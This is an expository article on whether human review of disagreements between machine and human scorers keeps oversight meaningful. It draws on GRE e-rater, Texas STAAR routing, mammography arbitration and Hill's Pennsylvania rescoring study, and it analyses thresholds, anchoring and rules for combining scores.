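# Human Review of Machine-Human Scoring Disagreements: Does It Keep Oversight Meaningful?

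## What disagreement-triggered human review is

In disagreement-triggered human review, a machine and a person each judge the same case, such as a student's essay or a mammogram. Another person examines the case only if the two answers differ by more than an allowed amount.

The main attraction of disagreement-triggered review is that it saves labor. Having two people judge every case is expensive, and sometimes there are too few qualified people. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists in the UK, forecast to reach 40% by 2028. A machine can replace one of the two people while a person still decides the disputes. This may be human oversight, depending on which cases reach the person, what the person looks at, and how the rule uses the person's answer.

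### One essay from start to finish

A trained rater might read an essay from a graduate admissions test and give it a 4, while a scoring program, which works from measurable features of the text, gives it a 3. Software then compares the gap between the scores with a discrepancy threshold, the size of disagreement at which the rules require another human judgment.

Whether a person rereads this essay depends on the threshold. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), describes a program that called for another human rating when the scores differed by more than one point. A 4 and a 3 differ by exactly one, so under that rule nobody rereads the essay. Under a rule that acted on a gap of one full point, the same essay would be a disputed case, which is a case on which the machine and the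 first human judge differ by more than the rule allows. It would go to a resolver, the person or panel who settles disputed cases. The resolver is called an adjudicator by testing companies and an arbitrator in screening.

Suppose the resolver reads the essay and gives it a 3. The program must now produce one result from three scores. A check score is a machine score used only to decide whether another person must read the essay, and it doesn't count in the result. A contributory score is a machine score that is averaged with the human scores. The writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, has used check scores. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a sequence in which the human score stands if there is no discrepancy, and the average of two human scores replaces it if there is one. Some programs let a senior rater's score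 replace all the others.

| Rule for combining the scores | Nobody rereads the essay | A resolver rereads it and gives a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Check score; average the human scores | 4 | 3.5 |
| Contributory score; average all scores equally | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Check score; the resolver's score replaces the rest | 4 | 3 |

So the essay can come out anywhere from 3 to 4 with no change in what the rater or the program made of it.

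If the resolver had given a 2, the two human scores would be two points apart, and in the GRE sequence that brings in another human reader. Rounding can also affect whether an essay is reviewed, because many scoring programs produce decimals while people give whole numbers. A machine score of 3.4 is 0.6 away from the rater's 4, but a full point away once the software rounds it to 3. If the threshold for review fell between those two differences, the essay would be reviewed only if the machine score were rounded.

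### Essays, mammograms and posts

The procedure is most explicit in essay testing. In the check-score version, a person scores the essay first, the machine's score is used as a comparison, and more human raters resolve any disagreement. The machine can also score first. In Texas, according to the Texas Education Agency, an automated engine scores written answers on the state's school tests, and at least 25 percent of them then go to human scorers.

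Breast screening used human review to settle disagreements between readers before it used AI. In the UK's national program, two readers examine each mammogram, and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Local rules determine which cases go to arbitrators for a final decision. Warren and colleagues studied two London centers, one of which sent only disputed recalls to arbitration, while the other sent every recall, including those both readers agreed on. Using past screens from 50,000 women, they replaced the second reader with an AI system, kept the first reader's decision, and had arbitrators working in pairs settle the resulting cases. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) explains that the arbitrators saw the human reader's opinion, the AI system's output, and the regions the system had highlighted.

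In content moderation, the machine usually judges first and often alone. Meta's *How review teams work* describes software that removes much of the offending material before anyone sees it. Posts that the software cannot confidently classify, for example as bullying, go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them up to specialists. A user's complaint may not reach a human reviewer, since Meta lets its technology decide some reports by itself. People do make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. Any disagreement is therefore mostly between the machine and the user, who is not a neutral second judge. Human review is also shrinking. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays employees' accounts of review teams cut to two-thirds or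 half of their former size. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people do.

### Disagreement, low confidence and sign-off

People often use "human review" for other arrangements, most commonly confidence routing, which sends a case to a person when the machine rates its own answer as unreliable, with no human score to compare. The Radiological Society of North America reported on a design of this kind for mammograms. The AI system estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. It settled the 38% of exams on which it was certain, and radiologists double-read the rest. Texas also routes low-confidence essays to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*.

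*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more formal version, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. The machine produces a set of answers rather than one, built so that the set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains only one answer, the machine's decision stands, and if it contains several, a person chooses. The essay would go to a human reader if the set contained 3 and 4, but not if it contained only 3.

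The other arrangement is sign-off, in which a person approves every machine decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate, because the process can't produce an outcome without it. They contrast it with a switch, a person who can step in and change the outcome of a process that otherwise runs without them. They point out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgment, is not overseeing the process even though it depends on them.

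Suppose an essay deserves a 5, but the machine gives it a 3 with high confidence. Under confidence routing, nobody reviews the essay and the 3 stands. Under sign-off, a person reviews it with the 3 already attached. Under disagreement-triggered review, a rater reads it without seeing the machine's score and gives it a 5, and the two-point gap exposes the problem. Comparing two independent judgments can therefore catch errors that the machine makes with high confidence. But it requires a human judgment on every case, which is the labor that confidence routing saves. In Baum and Laux's terms, the resolver is a gate for disputed cases and has no part in the others.

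### Judging alone and judging after the machine

The comparison only works if the person's judgment is independent, meaning that its errors are not caused by having seen the machine's answer. The rater who gave the essay a 4 before seeing any machine score judged it independently. The usual safeguard is blind review, in which the reviewer has not been shown the earlier judgments. Blind review is not universal, even between humans. The British screening services that Xi and Golden describe differed in whether the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.

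A machine and a human who score independently in this sense can still make a shared error, meaning that both get a case wrong in the same way and no disagreement appears. For example, a rater and a program might both overrate long essays even though neither had access to the other's score. Finding such cases takes a random audit, in which people review randomly chosen cases, including those on which machine and human agreed.

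Anchoring is the pull of a number or answer seen first on the judgment made afterwards. Suppose that a rater who would have given an essay a 5 sees the machine's 3 and settles on a 4. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (advice − initial judgment)

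In this example, the weight is (4 − 5) ÷ (3 − 5), or 0.5. Zero means that the person ignored the advice, 1 means that they adopted it completely, and a negative value means that they moved away from it. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. But the rater's adjustment also prevents the review, because under a rule that sends differences of more than one point to a resolver, a 5 against a 3 would have qualified and a 4 against a 3 does not.

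Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. A rater shows automation bias if they notice that an essay is off topic but still confirm the machine's score of 5. Anchoring, by contrast, can pull a judgment partway toward the machine's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Rosbach and colleagues looked for both in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate in view. The AI generally improved their performance, but it also led them to abandon correct estimates for wrong ones at a rate of about 7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in other AI-assisted decisions, though its size seems to vary by task, interface and accountability.

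### A working test of "meaningful"

A review is meaningful only if it reaches the cases that are wrong, the reviewer brings information that the machine's answer does not contain, and the reviewer's view can change the result.

The routing rule determines which essays a reviewer sees, and even a skilled reviewer can't correct errors in the others. If a rater gives an essay a 4 and the machine gives it a 3, but it deserves a 2, a rule that sends only gaps of more than one point to review will miss both errors. Most accounts of oversight focus on the overseer instead. Sterz and colleagues, who treat "meaningful" and "effective" oversight as the same thing, require that the overseer have causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. These conditions are sensible, but an overseer can meet all of them for the cases they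 receive and still never receive the ones that matter.

The information can come from outside the machine's inputs, as when a radiologist knows the patient's history. It can also come from a fresh reading of the same material, since a person may follow an argument that the scoring program only measured. A resolver who looks at two scores and picks the more plausible one adds very little information. Reviewers can also come to fail this part of the test gradually, which blind review does not prevent. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who, after working for a long time with an automated warning system in intensive care, has come to see danger in the system's terms and partly thinks in its categories even when overruling an alert.

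Resolvers can have more or less power to change the result. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems to have influence, as with a stop button that does not work. Averaging the two scores reduces the resolver's influence without removing it. If the first rater gave a 4 and the resolver correctly gives a 3, the average of 3.5 keeps half of the original error. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list authority, skill and willingness among the things an overseer needs, and add that intervention must be feasible given the effort, delay and cost. A resolver with full authority may still have little power in practice if they have only forty seconds per case.

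Each step in the process limits what the next can correct. Suppose 100 results are wrong. The threshold sends 40 of them to resolvers, who recognize the error in 30. If the resolver's score counts for half of the final average, those 30 results improve but remain wrong, ten go through review unchanged, and 60 are never reviewed.

### Following and dismissing

A reviewer who receives a case the machine scored wrongly, and has the power to fix it, may still follow the machine. Reviewers can also dismiss the machine when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls these over-reliance and under-reliance, and reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.

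A person who avoids one of these faults may or may not have the other. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both faults in 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were better calibrated than similar members of the public, meaning that their trust tracked the quality of the advice more closely. As an example of dismissal at its worst, Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

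Dismissal of the machine's judgment matters a lot for resolvers, because in a disputed case a human colleague has already disagreed with the machine. In the British screening study, arbitrators overruled the AI system in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Skepticism toward machines can be both useful and harmful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists an earlier reading from either an AI system or a colleague. With the correctness of that reading held constant, the radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading if it came from the AI system. They also rejected 13 of the AI system's correct findings.

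The rate at which reviewers overrule a machine is a poor measure of whether they are thinking for themselves. If a machine is right on 90 out of 100 yes-or-no cases and a reviewer reverses 20 of the 100 at random, the reviewer will on average correct two errors and create 18 new ones. The 20% override rate would still suggest independent judgment.

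## How testing programs choose what a person rereads

Under the GRE check score, essays that go to a second person almost always do so because the machine and human scores disagree, and ETS has published enough to show which essays these are. Texas has far more answers to score and sends them to people mostly for other reasons.

### The half-point rule

ETS's scoring program, e-rater, measures 11 features of an essay. Nine concern writing quality, such as grammar and organization, and two concern vocabulary specific to the topic. E-rater combines the features into one score, using a statistical method called regression to find the weights that best predict human scores.

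ETS originally wanted to know whether e-rater could replace one of the two people who scored every GRE essay. At the time, test takers wrote an issue essay, which argues for a position, and an argument essay, which criticizes someone else's reasoning. Researchers tried e-rater on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007 that two people had already scored. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, report that e-rater did well on average. On issue essays, its scores correlated more closely with a person's than two people's scores did with each other.

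Some groups of test takers were an exception. E-rater's scores were up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human scores on issue essays from China, and up to 0.18 lower on argument essays by African American test takers. ETS therefore used the machine's score only as a check. If it differs from the rater's by more than 0.5 points, a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If those are more than one point apart, the essay gets a further reading.

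Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) confirm the threshold of 0.5 in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*. In effect, an essay goes to a second reader when the machine's score, once rounded, differs from the rater's. If the rater gives a 4, that score stands when the machine gives 3.6, but a 3.4 brings in a second reader.

ETS's half-point limit for e-rater is stricter than the one-point rule for human raters. ETS chose it because, at that limit, no group of test takers showed a difference in scores large enough to flag.

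This strictness requires more human scoring. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one human score. Every 100 issue essays would therefore need about 141 human readings, still roughly 30% fewer than the previous 200. In a simulation, the resulting scores correlated with undergraduate grades at 0.22, compared with 0.20 for scores from human raters alone.

An essay can also reach a second reader without any scoring disagreement. Filters flag essays that are repetitive, off topic, unusually long or short, or full of errors. They flagged about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays. The length filter originally flagged every essay over 800 words. Most of the essays it flagged had between 800 and 1,000 words, and in that range 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays had earned a 6, the top score. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words.

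Ramineni and colleagues say that a second person reads the essay, but they don't specify whether that reader can see the earlier scores or tell that the essay is disputed, so the review may not be blind. If the first score is visible, anchoring could pull the second score toward it, which would also make a third reading less likely.

### Which essays the rule selects

A human rater and e-rater can give an essay different scores because the rater made a mistake, the program has a flaw, or the two score essays in different ways. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, used statistical methods and human review to look for the causes of the group differences. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a rater might not give more than a 3 to any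 essay that never takes a position, however fluent it is. A weighted sum has no such limit, so good grammar and rich vocabulary can make up for the lack of a position.

Disagreements of this kind are worth a person's time because the second reader can judge something the program didn't measure. But Ramineni and Williamson considered faults in e-rater, in human scoring, and in both, rather than assuming the human score was better. They also found that the structure of the scoring scale strongly influenced the raters.

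Other disagreements are less informative. Wendler and Bridgeman include a study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students in which an early version of e-rater gave very high and very low scores less often than people did. A later study of 17,356 essays found a similar pattern across essay topics, with e-rater tending to score lower than people where human scores were high and higher where human scores were low. An essay that a rater correctly scores 6 gets a second reading unless the machine gives it at least 5.5. The rule therefore probably sends many excellent and very weak essays to a second reader even though the first reader was right.

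The choice of essays to reread can also affect the results, even though the results include no machine scores. Suppose an essay deserves a 4. The first rater is equally likely to give it a 3, 4 or 5, and any second reader correctly gives it a 4. The table compares an accurate machine score of 4.0 with a generous one of 4.6.

| First rater's score | Result if e-rater gives 4.0 | Result if e-rater gives 4.6 |
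|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5, after a second reading | 3.5, after a second reading |
| 4 | 4 | 4, after a second reading |
| 5 | 4.5, after a second reading | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.17 |

When the machine scores generously, the rule catches raters who are too harsh but misses those who are too lenient, so the average result drifts upward. A machine that favors one group of test takers could raise that group's scores in the same way when used as a check. In practice the effect seems to have been small. Wendler and Bridgeman report no group differences of concern under the check-score rule, and Ramineni and Williamson credit the rule with preventing an adverse impact on test takers' scores.

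### When a worse machine improves the result

In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), Breyer, Attali and colleagues at ETS also tested a worse scoring model, which they biased to simulate training on a less able group of test takers. The need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than they had before the change.

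This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose that all-human scoring means averaging two people's scores for every essay. Leaving aside the cases that need a third person, the check-score result differs from the all-human result as follows:

- if nobody rereads the essay, by (first score − second score) ÷ 2, where the second score is the one that another reader would have given;
- if a second person does reread it, by zero.

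Each rereading therefore replaces a one-person score with the score that the all-human system would have produced. If the machine disagreed with the first rater on every essay, a second person would read them all. The scores would then match all-human scoring perfectly, but the machine would save no labor.

A biased machine adds some essays to those that get a second reading and removes others. Suppose the bias lowers every machine score by 0.2. If the rater gives an essay a 4 and the machine's score drops from 3.6 to 3.4, the essay now gets a second reading. If the rater gives it a 3, the same drop means it no longer gets one. In Breyer and colleagues' simulation, the bias added more essays than it removed.

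The additional review was useful because it gave more test takers a score from two people, but that doesn't show that the biased model was good at finding mistakes. Choosing the same number of additional essays at random would also have moved the results closer to all-human scoring, so we would need to compare the model's choices with random ones to know whether they were any better. All-human scoring is also an imperfect benchmark, because two raters can agree on a wrong score.

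Still, the result is encouraging about one kind of failure. If a check-score machine drifts away from human judgment, the program first notices that it is paying more for human readers, and the scores themselves may stay accurate. If the machine instead drifted toward the raters' own errors, rereadings would fall, and the program would probably mistake this for an improvement.

### Letting the machine's score count

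The GMAT, a business school admissions test, used contributory scores for its essays. Siegert and Gu report in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment* that each essay received two ratings, one of which could come from a scoring program. If the ratings differed by more than one point, a human rater settled the difference. The reported score averaged the ratings across two essays.

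In *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) proposed that the GRE also combine human and machine scores instead of using the check score. They compared six ways of computing the score on six samples of essays.

The argument for this is that the machine's score contains some information about writing ability, and using that score only as a check discards the information whenever rater and machine agree. The study of 1,700 prospective graduate students gives an idea of how much. The figures are correlations of GRE essay scores with the students' grades in college courses that required a lot of writing, and with trained raters' grades for writing samples from their courses.

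| Source of the GRE essay score | Grades in writing courses | Graded writing samples |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| e-rater alone | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| One person and e-rater | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two people | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Two people and e-rater | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Adding an e-rater score to one person's score helped on both measures. It helped almost as much as a second person's score on course grades, but much less on the writing samples. Adding it to two people's scores did not help, and slightly lowered the correlation on the writing samples. The study used an early version of e-rater, so a current program might help more.

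The contributory scheme has a serious disadvantage for oversight because the machine's score affects nearly every result, including those that no second person reviews. If the program weighted the two scores equally, half of any machine bias toward a group would pass into that group's scores wherever the gap was too small for review. The reassuring result from the deliberately biased model applies to the check score, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for the contributory scheme.

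### The GRE and TOEFL in 2026

The GRE now has only one essay, a 30-minute issue task, according to ETS's *Overview of the Analytical Writing Measure*. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* tells test takers that e-rater scores their essays but doesn't explain how that score combines with a human one. Analysts also examine all essays with software that detects similar text. This separate human review is apparently aimed at copied work, since ETS refers readers to its policy on canceling scores.

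ETS's recent statistics also don't show whether it still uses the check score or has moved to something like the 2017 proposal. *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, which covers tests up to 2026, reports that "the two ratings" of an issue essay agree about 97% of the time. If these were a rater's score and a rounded e-rater score, the half-point rule would send only about 3% of essays to a second reader, compared with the 41% that ETS originally expected. But ETS doesn't specify whether the ratings come from people or from a machine.

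For TOEFL, ETS's English test for university applicants, a human rater and an AI system traditionally both scored every response, according to the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2025) describes the version of the test that began on January 21, 2026, in which the company's AI engine scores the writing and speaking responses, and human ratings are used to train the engine and "provide oversight". TOEFL Resources also quotes an ETS document that says human raters review a sample of the machine-scored responses.

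Most TOEFL essays no longer get a human score to compare with the machine's. If ETS randomly chooses the essays that people still score, their scoring works as a random audit. An audit can show that the engine scores a certain kind of essay inaccurately, and ETS could then retrain the engine. But the audit corrects a test taker's score only if that person's essay is in the sample.

### Texas: low confidence and a random sample

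Texas has published much more detail about its system. In spring 2024, students from third grade through high school wrote 9,690,388 answers for the state's reading and language arts tests, about a third of them essays and the rest short answers. A scoring engine from the company Cambium Assessment scored all of them. Just over 28% also went to human scorers, by three routes.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays | All answers |
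|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 634,980 (9.8%) | 291,526 (9.0%) | 926,506 (9.6%) |
| Unusual response | 103,508 (1.6%) | 118,963 (3.7%) | 222,471 (2.3%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 (16.3%) | 531,613 (16.5%) | 1,588,547 (16.4%) |
| Total | 1,795,422 (27.8%) | 942,102 (29.2%) | 2,737,524 (28.2%) |

Low confidence in the engine's score accounts for more than half of the answers a person rereads. For each question, a separate statistical model estimates how likely the engine's score is to match a human's, and roughly the lowest tenth of answers are meant to go to a person. The actual share was higher because Texas used two versions of the engine, one trained on earlier tests and one retrained on that spring's answers. An answer went to a person if confidence was low for either version's score.

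The Texas Education Agency withholds the engine's score from the people who score these answers, to keep the two judgments independent. The human score is final, whether or not it matches the engine's.

This is confidence routing plus a random audit, not a way of resolving disagreements between machine and human. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a comparison of human scores with those of a second reader, but when the engine and a person disagree, the only effect on that answer is that the human score replaces the engine's. Texas does have rules for other disagreements. Two people read every essay that goes to human scoring, and an expert steps in if their scores differ by more than one point on either part of the scoring guide. The engine also combines two models, and an essay can go to an expert as an unusual response if the models' scores differ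 by more than a point.

### How well the Texas routes work

The agency measured how often two people gave a short answer exactly the same score, and how often the engine matched the final human score.

| Short answers | Two people agree | Engine and final human score agree |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The confidence model finds answers that the engine has more trouble scoring. The engine's agreement with people falls by about 15 percentage points on these answers, while agreement between people falls by only six. People also find them harder to score, which makes sense because many lie on the border between two scores. The pattern is similar for essays. The engine exactly matched the final human score on 49% to 61% of essays in the random sample and 27% to 50% of the low-confidence ones, depending on the grade and the part of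 the scoring guide.

Agreement varied much more between questions than the averages show. On one tenth-grade question, the engine matched people on only 59.6% of low-confidence answers, while two people matched on 76.6%, so human scoring was clearly worthwhile. On one ninth-grade question, the engine matched people on 95.1% of low-confidence answers and two people matched on 94.6%, yet human scorers still went through 75,321 of those answers. Because the threshold is a percentile, it selects the answers in which the engine has the least confidence on each question, even when the engine scores that question very reliably.

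If the engine matched people on 87.1% of short answers overall and on 72.5% of the low-confidence ones, then by a rough estimate it matched them on about 90% of the rest, which nobody reread. A person would therefore have scored about one in ten of those answers differently. By the same arithmetic, two people would have differed on about one in seven, so many of the engine's differences are probably close calls and not machine errors.

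The random sample makes this kind of estimate possible because it includes answers that the engine scored with high confidence. Texas also used part of the sample, about 29% of the short answers, to retrain and validate the engine during the testing season. Two human raters had agreed on most of the answers available for this, so the engine had fewer contested cases to learn from.

The sample leaves out answers that the software scores as zero before any routing because they are blank, mostly copied, too short, or written mainly in Spanish. An essay counts as too short if it has fewer than nine words, and as mostly copied if 80% of it matches the reading passage or the instructions. About 10% of the essays, some 320,000, received a zero this way, and in third grade nearly 16% did. Most of these zeros are surely right, but no person checks them unless someone pays for rescoring, so the audit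 can't show how often the rule is wrong.

Texas did have people check another rule of this type, which sends an answer to an expert when it consists largely of words that were not in the engine's training data. Experts read about 65,000 such answers and gave zeros to 97% to 100% of them, depending on the question. The agency is now considering whether to stop sending these answers to people. It can base that decision on the experts' scores, but it has no comparable evidence from spring 2024 for the automatic zeros.

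As of July 2026, the spring 2024 study was the newest of its kind on the Texas Education Agency's list of reports, so it isn't clear whether the routes or the agreement rates have changed since.

The two programs differ most in how they handle disagreements between a person and a machine. In the Texas random sample, the engine and the human scorers gave different scores to about 13% of the short answers. Under the GRE's check-score rule, such a mismatch would bring in a second reader. In Texas the human score stood, and only a quarter of the short answers that went to people got a second human reading to check the first score.

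## What another reading adds to a score

Another human reading is worth paying for only if it brings the final score closer to the one the essay deserves. Even an independent, careful resolver may not achieve this, because the gain also depends on how the program combines the resolver's score with the earlier ones.

### Four ways to settle a 2 and a 4

Suppose two readers give an essay a 2 and a 4, and a resolver gives it a 3. The program could average all three scores, use only the resolver's score, average the two closest scores, or average the two highest.

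The table applies each rule to this essay. It also shows what each rule's average squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, would be if three people read every essay. The calculation assumes that the readers are equally accurate, their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and none tends to be harsh or lenient.

| Rule | Result for 2, 4 and 3 | Average squared error (one reader = 1) |
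|---|---|---|
| Average the first two, with no resolver | 3 | 0.50 |
| Average all three | 3 | 0.33 |
| Resolver's score replaces the others | 3 | 1.00 |
| Average the closest pair | 2.5 or 3.5 | 0.64 |
| Average the two highest | 3.5 | 0.57 |

The resolver's 3 is equally far from the 2 and the 4, so the closest-pair rule needs a tiebreaker, and the choice of tiebreaker changes this student's score by a full point.

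The closest-pair rule is less accurate than averaging the first two scores and never calling a resolver. If m is the average of all three scores and d is the one the program discards, the remaining two average m + (m − d)/2. Discarding a score therefore moves the result away from it, and the closest-pair rule always discards the score farthest from m, which moves the result the most. Keeping the two highest scores always raises the result, by an average of about 0.42 times the standard deviation of one reader's errors.

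Replacement makes more sense if the resolver is an expert. But the expert's score is more accurate than the average of the first two only if the expert's average squared error is less than half that of an ordinary reader. Even then, a weighted average in which the expert's score counted most would be more accurate than replacement.

Discarding scores does help with blunders. If one reader skips the second page and gives a 2, but the other reader and the resolver both give a 4, averaging the two closest scores gives the correct 4, whereas averaging all three gives 3.33. So the best rule depends partly on whether disputes come from blunders or from ordinary differences in judgment.

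The choice of rule also makes its benefit harder to measure. Johnson, Penny and Gordon (2000), in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*, studied how these methods relate to consistency between raters. Consistency can be misleading here, because discarding the outlying score leaves scores that agree better, whether or not they are more accurate. Exact agreement is a particularly poor guide. Abedi, Baker and Herl (1995), in *Comparing Reliability Indices Obtained by Different Approaches for Performance Assessments*, found that it falls as raters are added, even though other measures of reliability improve considerably.

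### Rereading four papers out of five

A better test is to have two separate teams score the same essays, each using the full procedure, and compare their final results. Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, did this with data from Pennsylvania's state writing test. More than 1,500 students each wrote four essays, which two teams of three scorers read. Because each team's third scorer had already read every essay, Hill could work out what any rule for rereading would have produced.

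Two scorers each gave a paper 1 to 4 points in each of five domains, for a combined maximum of 40, and Hill set the pass mark at 25. He first compared the two most extreme policies, rereading no papers and rereading every paper on which the first two scorers disagreed in any domain.

| | Reread nothing | Reread every disputed paper |
|---|---|---|
| Papers rescored | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' totals | .85 | .85 |
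| Average difference between totals | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Totals within 2 points of each other | 56% | 68% |
| Passed by one team, failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

For every 1,000 papers, each team would have done 790 extra readings, and the two teams would have contradicted each other on about seven fewer papers. Hill concluded that he could not recommend rereading as a general process.

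Most of the rise in close agreement from 56% to 68%, the only impressive result, came from rounding. When two scorers gave a paper a 2 and a 3 in a domain, their combined score for it was 5. After the rereading, that score was nearly always even, such as 4 or 6, so the paper's total was nearly always even too.

If both teams round odd totals up to the next even number, this can't reduce the number of papers on which they agree within two points, and it may increase it. Totals already within two points stay within two points. A three-point gap becomes either two or four points, because both totals are now even. Totals of 27 and 30 become 28 and 30, which count as close. Totals of 28 and 31 become 28 and 32, but they didn't count as close before rounding either.

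To make the comparison fair, Hill rounded up the odd totals in the group without rereading, which raised close agreement in that group from 56% to 64%. Rereading 79% of the papers accounted for only the remaining four percentage points of difference between the groups.

### Why the extra scores added so little

A third reading should have helped more than this. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable a score becomes when a program averages more readings of the same quality:

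new reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the present reliability and n is the number of readings divided by the present number. The correlation between teams' two-reader totals was .85, and going from two readings to three makes n equal to 1.5. The predicted correlation is 1.5 × .85 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × .85), or about .89. Adding a third reading to only 79% of the papers would lower the prediction to about .88, but the correlation Hill found was still .85.

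The formula assumes that the program averages all the readings, but the even totals show that Pennsylvania's procedure, as Hill modeled it, did not. Hill doesn't explain how the third score entered the total, but most likely it agreed with one of the first two and the other was dropped.

This discards useful information. Suppose a paper's organization falls exactly between a 2 and a 3. One scorer gives it a 2 and the other a 3, and their total of 5 is as accurate as the scale allows. A resolver who has to choose a whole number changes the total to 4 or 6, and both are wrong. Averaging all three scores and doubling the result to keep the same scale would give the paper 4.67 or 5.33.

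Using disagreement to choose the papers may have a deeper problem. If two readers' errors follow the same bell curve, the gap between their scores doesn't indicate how accurate their average is. A 2 and a 4 are then as likely to average to the right score as two 3s. Large gaps are informative when some essays are much harder to score than others or some readers are careless, because these cases produce both wide gaps and bad averages. Hill's results suggest that most of the Pennsylvania disputes were ordinary variation between competent readers.

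His study is a limited guide to machine scoring because all the scorers were people, the resolvers were not experts, and agreement between teams does not prove accuracy. A human reading may also add more to a machine's score than to another person's, because a person and a machine are more likely than two people to have different weaknesses. Another reading can help if the program keeps the earlier human score, as ETS found in its study of prospective graduate students.

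### Rereading only near the pass mark

Hill then looked at a cheaper approach, adding extra readings where they might change a pass or a fail. He compared four rules for a single paper.

| Rule | Papers rescored | Failed by both teams | Passed by one team, failed by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass only if both scorers pass it | 0% | 33% | 18% |
| Pass if either scorer passes it | 0% | 18% | 14% |
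| If the scorers split, the resolver decides | 18% | 26% | 13% |
| Reread totals of 21 to 24 and keep the two highest scores | 19% | 18% | 12% |

These rules did about as well as rereading every dispute, with less than a quarter of the rereading. But most of the improvement required no rereading. Letting a paper pass if either scorer passed it cut the contradictions from 18% to 14%, and adding a resolver cut them only to 13% or 12%.

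The choice of rule also affects how many papers pass. Both teams failed 26% of papers when a resolver settled splits, but 18% when the program kept the two highest scores. A state that adopted the two-highest rule to improve consistency would also make the test easier to pass, perhaps without meaning to.

Pennsylvania planned to judge students on three papers. Hill tested five rules on three-paper totals, and under each rule the teams contradicted each other on 8% to 9% of the 1,719 students. The best rule produced 146 contradictions and the worst produced 150. Having students write two more papers improved consistency far more than any way of rereading the first.

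The rule that required the least rescoring was to reread only the work of students whose three-paper total was within four points of passing. It meant rescoring 7% of papers, compared with 15% to 28% for the other rules that used rereading. The rule was impractical at the time because staff would have had to find each student's three sheets of paper, but Hill noted that it would be simple with scanned images.

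Texas has since adopted a similar policy. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the state's House Bill 8 requires automatic rescoring by hand of certain reading and language arts tests from the 2027–28 school year. The agency started early, in December 2025, with the essays of students who were one point short of the next performance level.

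This puts the extra readings where a single point matters most. It is also one-sided, because a student who reached the level by one lucky point does not get a rereading. Suppose two students deserve the same score, just below the level. If the first reading gives one of them a point too many, that student passes without a rereading. The other student's work is read again, which gives that student a second chance to receive the same extra point.

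### What the Texas rescores can tell us

Texas parents and school districts can also ask for a person to rescore a written answer, and the results are now the main public evidence in a dispute over the state's scoring engine. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that Texas received requests for about 21,600 reading tests that year and changed the scores of nearly 6,200, or 28%. Of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted, 35% came back with higher scores. The year before, about 43% of the district's requests succeeded.

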